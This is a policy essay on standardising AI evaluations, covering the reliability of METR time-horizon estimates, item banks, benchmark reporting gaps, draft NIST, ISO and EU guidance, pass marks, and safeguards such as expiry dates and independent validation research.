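Long tasks are also scarce. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, as Understanding AI noted. With so few tasks, evaluators can't easily tell whether a high score comes from leaked tasks or real strength. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7, when METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.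 The drop came almost entirely from a handful of optimisation tasks, which the model seems to be especially good at.

The choice of curve fitted to the results also affects the score. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and its estimates of recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. METR also tried altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

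Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked whether human time tracks difficulty. They fitted a Rasch-type model to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and estimated each task's difficulty from the AI results and its human time. Difficulty and human time were closely related overall. But between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They see no reason in advance to expect the relationship to hold for longer tasks, which METR needs most. They suggest plotting the models' estimated abilities directly when human time is a poor guide. Once rescaled, these abilities nearly matched the horizons from a version of METR's method.

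METR's time horizon trend is more dependable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecaster can probably accept that uncertainty, but a regulator's 8-hour threshold might in effect be anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours.

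### Item banks

Evaluators can avoid converting scores between two fixed tests by drawing a different test each time from an item bank of calibrated questions, such as PROMIS in health research. Suppose a bank holds 5,000 science questions and each test uses 500. If the questions on one test all have difficulty 0.3, a pass mark set at an ability of 0.85 becomes 63% correct on that test. Maintainers can retire leaked questions and add new ones by including them, unscored, in later tests.

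A bank can also make old data comparable. PROMIS has served as the common scale for several older depression and anxiety questionnaires. Krause and colleagues explain that researchers can then use a conversion table to compare results from different questionnaires. They suggest that funders require developers of new questionnaires to place them on an existing scale. They also warn that a bank is not self-sustaining, since PROMIS depends on continued outside funding and a network of research sites.

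AI evaluators have trouble keeping questions secret while they calibrate them, a problem health researchers don't have. To estimate how hard a question is, evaluators have to put it to models, and if they use a company's online service, the company receives the question. They can run open-weight models on their own computers, but the best of these are some months behind the leading models. If no open model can solve a question, the evaluators know only that it is too hard for those models. The questions they most need for testing the strongest systems are therefore the hardest to calibrate in secret.

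Item banks work much better for short questions than for agent tasks. METR had trouble finding and timing 31 long tasks, so a bank of several thousand is probably far off.

### When the old series has to end

Evaluators can make a conversion table for any two tests that rank models in roughly the same order, even if the tests measure different things. In METR's study, project maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that passed automated tests, so someone could convert an automated score of 80% into an acceptance rate of 40%. But if developers then trained their models to write tidier code, the acceptance rate might rise to 60% while the automated score stayed at 80%, and the table would be wrong.

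One way to check for this is to compute the link separately for different groups of models. If both tests measure the same construct, the groups should give about the same answer. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering would fail this check if they were treated as two versions of one test. GPT-6 Astra scores 6 points higher in mathematics than in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, and its mathematics score must be below Astra's record of 170, so its gap is under 3 points. A conversion based on Astra would be off by more than 3 points for Fable.

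Changing the kind of task can have a much larger effect. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. METR published its next revision in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the revision added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgment. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A maintainer who added such results to a series based on well-specified software tasks could make progress seem to stall when only the kind of task had changed.

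Physicists could revise the temperature scale and still convert old readings because every version aimed at the same absolute temperature. The people who run a benchmark can likewise convert old scores after correcting wrong answers or replacing leaked questions, because the benchmark still aims to measure the same thing. If they replace a coding benchmark's automated tests with software maintainers' judgment of the code because passing the tests was the wrong thing to measure, they have to end the old series of scores and start another under a new name. They can run both for a while so that users see how the results differ. But no formula will convert the old pass mark into a new one, so someone will have to decide how much unacceptable code to allow.

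## Which parts of an evaluation can be fixed first

Some people take a middle position on early standards. They would agree now on the parts of an evaluation where mistakes are easy to undo, and leave the others until researchers know more. For example, a glossary's editors can replace a bad term in the next edition, but if the makers of a benchmark decide that it measures the wrong thing, they have to end the old series of scores and set a new pass mark. NIST's ranking of topics, which puts terminology and test methods ahead of test datasets, is one version of this position.

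The expected cost of agreeing too early is roughly

chance of choosing wrongly × (harm per year × years until repair + cost of switching)

Suppose a committee can agree on a reporting form now, or wait two years and be sure of choosing a good one. Agreement is worth 5 units a year, so waiting loses 10. If the committee acts now, it has a 50% chance of choosing a bad form, which would do 1 unit of harm in the year before it was replaced. Replacing it would lose another unit. The expected loss from acting now is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is less than 10, so the committee should act now. Suppose a pass mark is also worth 5 units a year and has the same 50% chance of being wrong, but a bad one would do 6 units of harm a year for four years and replacing it would lose another 4. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 28 = 14, which is more than 10, so the committee should wait.

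### Vocabulary

Evaluators already use different words for the same thing. NIST AI 800-2 calls adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities "performance optimisation". The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it "capability elicitation", although the network built on NIST's draft. The network also uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, and notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. A company required to submit "three evaluations" could therefore send three question sets or three complete studies.

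A bad choice of term does little damage, because changing a word doesn't change anyone's results. For example, NIST's newest drafts use "SI" where ISO and the network write "AI". One of these drafts, a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on AI systems, is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). Readers have to learn that the two abbreviations mean the same thing, but evaluators don't have to rerun any tests.

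Standardizing the words for constructs is riskier. A committee's definition of "deception" would influence which questions people write, and after some years people might treat the definition as a discovery, as psychiatrists did with the DSM-III criteria. When NIST published its draft, it asked which terms the field should standardize. "Attempt" and "token limit" are good candidates. For "deception" or "reasoning", a glossary could list several definitions and give the purpose of each.

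### Reporting

Reporting rules leave evaluators free to use any method, so a bad rule mostly wastes their time. The potential gain is large because published results leave out so much. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) draws on 730 recommendations from 52 studies that proposed evaluation practices or reporting standards, and on interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff. It presents a public tool that brings together what a benchmark is meant to measure, how it was run and on which model.

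They applied the tool to about 102,000 published results, covering 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

- 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one setting that another team would need to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, the tool looks for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of the output.
- No result on an agent benchmark recorded the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent.
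- For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results. The developers gave none of the basic settings, and the outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.
- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended documentation, or about 3 of 28 fields.

Some of these gaps may be the fault of the software that collected the results, not of the people who published them.

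In 181 cases, different organisations reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than 5 percentage points. Random variation, which the tool does not account for, probably explains only a small part of the disagreement. On a 100-question test with the same inconsistency as in the science example (W = 0.04), two runs would differ by more than 5 points only about 8% of the time.

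A complete record can still describe a poor evaluation. A developer could enter "general intelligence" under what a benchmark measures and get credit for filling in the field. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their completeness score does not measure rigour. They also decided against a compulsory checklist, partly because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand. But voluntary cards will have gaps, and compulsory ones may attract boilerplate. A short compulsory list could avoid much of both problems if it covered only choices every evaluator has to make anyway, such as the number of attempts, the output limit, the tools and the version of the harness.

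Publishing the result for each question goes further, because outsiders can then look for flaws in what a test measures. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives an example from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning problems. One task states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right. One group contained all 240 questions with the answer "sheep", and another contained 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf". Scores therefore depended on which animals a model tended to name as well as on its ability to make deductions, a flaw that average scores would have hidden.

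The same data can also support a benchmark. MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU, was designed to demand more reasoning. When the researchers analysed its results, the main differences between models appeared to match kinds of reasoning more closely than school subjects. This evidence is weaker because GPT-5 drafted the descriptions of those kinds of reasoning, which the researchers then revised.

Critics object that developers can train on published questions. The paper suggests holding some questions back, giving access only to verified users, or releasing everything after a fixed delay. Critics also object to the extra work of converting, checking and storing the data, although evaluators already have the models' answers and don't need to rerun anything. The risk of leaks deserves more caution than the workload because a published question can't be made secret again, whereas a committee can simplify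 a burdensome form the following year.

### Procedure

The International Network advises evaluators to grade every model's answers with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, but to choose prompts and settings according to their purpose. An evaluator measuring the most a model can do should find a prompt that suits it, whereas a study of how a model serves customers should resemble a real customer conversation. The distinction is sensible, because inconsistent grading can create differences in scores that have nothing to do with the models. A shared AI grader can still favour one model, so the network also suggests using several graders.

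Some of the network's advice would hold for almost any construct, such as keeping full logs, labeling each version of a test, and never reporting results on questions used to improve the prompt. Specific numbers are harder to fix. The network suggests using 70–80% of the questions to adjust the prompt and other settings and 20–30% for the final score. For the 500-question science test, that could leave as few as 100 questions for scoring. At 80% correct, the margin for generalized accuracy would grow from ±3.5 points to ±7.8. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions matters more. If a regulator copied the percentages into law without that explanation, small benchmarks would become much less useful.

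The guidance leaves out agent evaluations, tests of tendencies, red-teaming, human uplift studies and assessments that need specialist experts. This is partly because the network expects new outside evaluators to begin with automated tests. But members also still had open questions about testing agents when they met in Seoul in July, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The most settled advice therefore covers the tests that are easiest to automate. The network warns that automation can push evaluators towards constructs that a machine can score and away from the ones they care about.

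Singapore has proposed a consensus standard, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, that would cover red-teaming as well as benchmarking for systems that take text and produce text. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. Its red-teaming would cover attacks through prompts but not, for example, attacks that corrupt the training data. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, which reproduces the proposal, the standard would list the concerns an assessment must address but set no numerical requirements, such as a minimum number of prompts.

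The project is at an early stage. It started on 12 September 2025, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a page from Germany's standards body, and ISO lists it as an approved work item with a working group draft. If it takes the usual three years, it will appear around September 2028.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also leaves the choice of test open. It requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and gives question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies as examples of suitable methods. This flexibility avoids making a bad test the standard, but officials and companies then have to agree on how much evidence of validity is enough.

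| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it sets out | What evaluators still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft guidance | Steps for choosing, running and reporting a benchmark | Benchmark, prompts and settings |
| International Network's guidance | Final, voluntary | Consistent grading, separate data for adjusting prompts, version labels | Prompts and settings, according to purpose |
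| NIST's TEVV-Athlon | Draft guidance | A four-stage method for designing an assessment | The tests themselves |
| EU Code of Practice | Final; companies choose whether to sign | Validity and reproducibility | Tests that meet those requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Early draft of a consensus document | Concerns to address in benchmarking and red-teaming | Numbers, such as how many prompts to use |

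NIST describes the practices in AI 800-2 as preliminary and asked commenters which were established and which were emerging. Keeping these labels in the final version would help regulators require the established practices and leave the emerging ones voluntary.

### Procedures that allow different answers

Flexible procedures may not produce comparable numbers. The government institutes that got different SQuAD2.0 scores for the same model could all have been following the network's guidance, which lets prompts vary with the purpose of the evaluation.

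TEVV-Athlon allows even larger differences. NIST intends organisations to design an assessment around their own goals, using "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts they care about. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents this as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. Suppose two hospitals use TEVV-Athlon to assess the same model. One has nurses check 200 of its summaries of patient notes, and the other gives it a medical examination. Each hospital may learn what it needs, but nobody can combine the results or use them to rank the model against another.

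This is a serious drawback for a buyer comparing ten models, but less serious for the science of evaluation. Because the two hospitals used independent methods, a disagreement between them could reveal a flaw that neither would have found alone. Flexible procedures therefore depend on strict reporting, with both hospitals publishing their methods in enough detail for someone to compare them.

A general procedure can also be too narrow. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers told NIST that its draft concentrated on capability and should give equal attention to the reliability of AI agents. Reliability here covers whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with small changes in its instructions, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids causing serious harm when it does.

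Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks five times and succeed on 70% of attempts. The first always solves the same 70 tasks. The second has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so it solves only about 17 tasks all five times (0.7⁵ = 0.168). A company could give the first agent its 70 tasks and leave the rest to people, but it couldn't divide the work this way with the second.

The Princeton researchers object that the draft presents the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Averaging repeated runs hides a model's inconsistency, which may matter more than the average to someone who plans to rely on the model. An evaluator could follow the procedure correctly and report only a precise average, without showing how much the results varied between runs.

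Their evidence comes from 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. They call the findings preliminary and note that they used a limited set of benchmarks. They found that wrong answer keys can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. A rule that required reliability scores on flawed benchmarks could therefore mislead people in a new way.

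The researchers approved of the draft's overall structure, and NIST had already acknowledged in the draft that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. NIST can still expand the draft easily. If regulators had already made it mandatory, developers might have spent years improving average scores before anyone asked for the other measures.

### Task sets and pass marks

A shared task set allows direct comparisons, but any leaked or broken questions affect every result. Public bodies are still starting to offer or support shared tests, such as NIST's AITE programme and Scale AI's DualChem. These tests are useful if they have version numbers and names that don't overstate what they measure. For example, "Score on chemistry set 1.0" is still accurate even if the set turns out to be a poor measure of danger.

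Pass marks are the hardest part of an evaluation to postpone, because someone has to decide whether to release each new model. They are also the most dangerous to get wrong, since a pass mark on one test fixes the questions and much of the procedure too. A regulator can avoid some of this danger by stating the threshold as an outcome. For example, a company might need extra safeguards if its model raised the share of novices who can complete a dangerous task from 20% to 40%. Evaluators could then use any valid test to show whether a model reaches the threshold, and replace a bad test without changing the policy. The EU Code similarly has companies define their own risk levels in terms of what a model can do.

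The drawback of an outcome threshold is that a company and a regulator may disagree about whether the evidence shows that a model has crossed it. With a fixed score they could settle the matter quickly, but possibly wrongly. Until evaluators can connect scores with real outcomes, officials will have to use judgement with either kind of threshold, and an outcome threshold at least makes that judgement visible.

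### Authority without agreement

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that calling evaluations "standards" gives them authority they have not earned. In other industries, people usually agree on a standard first and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. In AI, companies and researchers publish tests, and policymakers may treat them as if experts and affected groups had already agreed on them. A company that writes a test for fairness or child safety can then look like an expert on the subject.

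Their evidence comes mainly from how companies and governments talk about evaluations, so it does not show how much a label changes decisions. But the current documents fit their argument in one respect. ISO is producing general requirements by consensus, while companies and research groups write most of the tests that determine what those requirements mean in practice. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind MLPerf, notes that ISO/IEC 42119-3 and another testing standard cite its benchmarks as examples. A committee may intend only to illustrate a requirement, but a cautious company will probably see the named benchmark as the safest choice.

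Abdu and Jacobs do not think that turning evaluations into formal standards would solve the problem, because powerful companies can also dominate standards committees. They want specialists in the relevant harms, and the people affected by AI systems, to help decide what should count as success on a test. Their input would have been useful in the international joint exercise on AI agents, where annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send a doctor a patient's name. Privacy lawyers and patients can contribute at least as much to that question as AI evaluators can.

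Outsiders can't easily tell how widely commenters on NIST AI 800-2 share these concerns, because NIST did not plan to publish the responses and they mostly see those that commenters release themselves. In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of civil-rights and civil-society groups praised NIST for trying to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and wanted the work expanded, so support for common methods extends beyond industry.

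According to BSI's page on ISO/IEC 42119-8, companies, including model developers, increasingly ask for standard approaches because current ones are fragmented. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with testing for cars and aircraft, and called for funding for both measurement and research on measurement. Abdu and Jacobs interpret this as an argument for delaying regulation and keeping industry experts in charge. His testimony may have that effect, but his claim about the science is consistent with the reviews of benchmark validity.

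### Three safeguards

Regulators could accept several methods instead of one. This lets errors that affect particular models partly average out, and keeps rival methods in use. It also lets developers choose whichever test gives their model the highest score, which Abdu and Jacobs already see as a weakness of AI evaluation. Suppose four methods are right on average, but each method's error on a given model has a standard deviation of 4 points. A developer that runs all four and publishes only the highest score will overstate the model's ability by about 4.1 points on average. If it publishes all four scores, their average has no such bias, and its typical error is 2 points.

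Accepting several methods therefore works only if developers must either publish every result or commit to a method in advance. The International Network considers it best practice to write down and review the plan before testing. Evaluation Cards include a field for a link to such a plan, but Reuel and colleagues found it blank for every benchmark. The field is new, so the blanks don't prove that nobody plans in advance, but readers currently have no easy way to check.

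Running four methods also costs more than running one. Regulators could require one inexpensive common test as a "good enough" minimum, as mental-health funders do with their questionnaires, plus at least one different method that the developer chooses.

An expiry date deals with tests that people keep using out of habit. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that by 2023 RealToxicityPrompts, a popular test for offensive output, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but researchers still used it widely after 2024. Evaluation Cards have a field for whether a benchmark is current, deprecated or superseded, but nobody had filled that in either. If a standard lapses on a known date unless it is renewed, its users have to reconsider it together. In the ten-laboratory example, this would remove the fear of being the first to change.

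A single timetable would not suit every layer of an evaluation. ISO normally reviews technical specifications such as 42119-8 after three years, which is reasonable for general requirements but far too long for a task set like FrontierMath's Tier 4. A task set could instead expire when the best models score over 90%, or when an audit finds more than 5% of its tasks broken. Either rule needs a fallback, because if a law depends on a test that expires before its replacement is ready, developers might face no requirement. The law could require them to report results from two other accepted tests until officials approve a new one.

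Neither safeguard can show that a test measures the wrong thing. Accepted methods may all share the same flaw, and a committee may renew a bad test because it has heard no complaints. Someone has to compare scores with evidence from outside the test, so funded validation research is the most important of the three. Item-level data would make some of this research cheaper, since researchers could reuse answers that evaluators have already paid for. Comparisons with real use would still require paying people for their time, as when METR had software maintainers review AI-written fixes.

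The funded studies have to be independent, and their findings have to affect whether a test is kept. Developers know most about their models, but they benefit when a favourable test stays in use, so they should not choose which studies get published. Translation researchers had good evidence against BLEU for years before most of them changed their habits. A standards body could refuse to renew a test unless, since the last edition, an independent team had compared its scores with results outside the test and published the findings.
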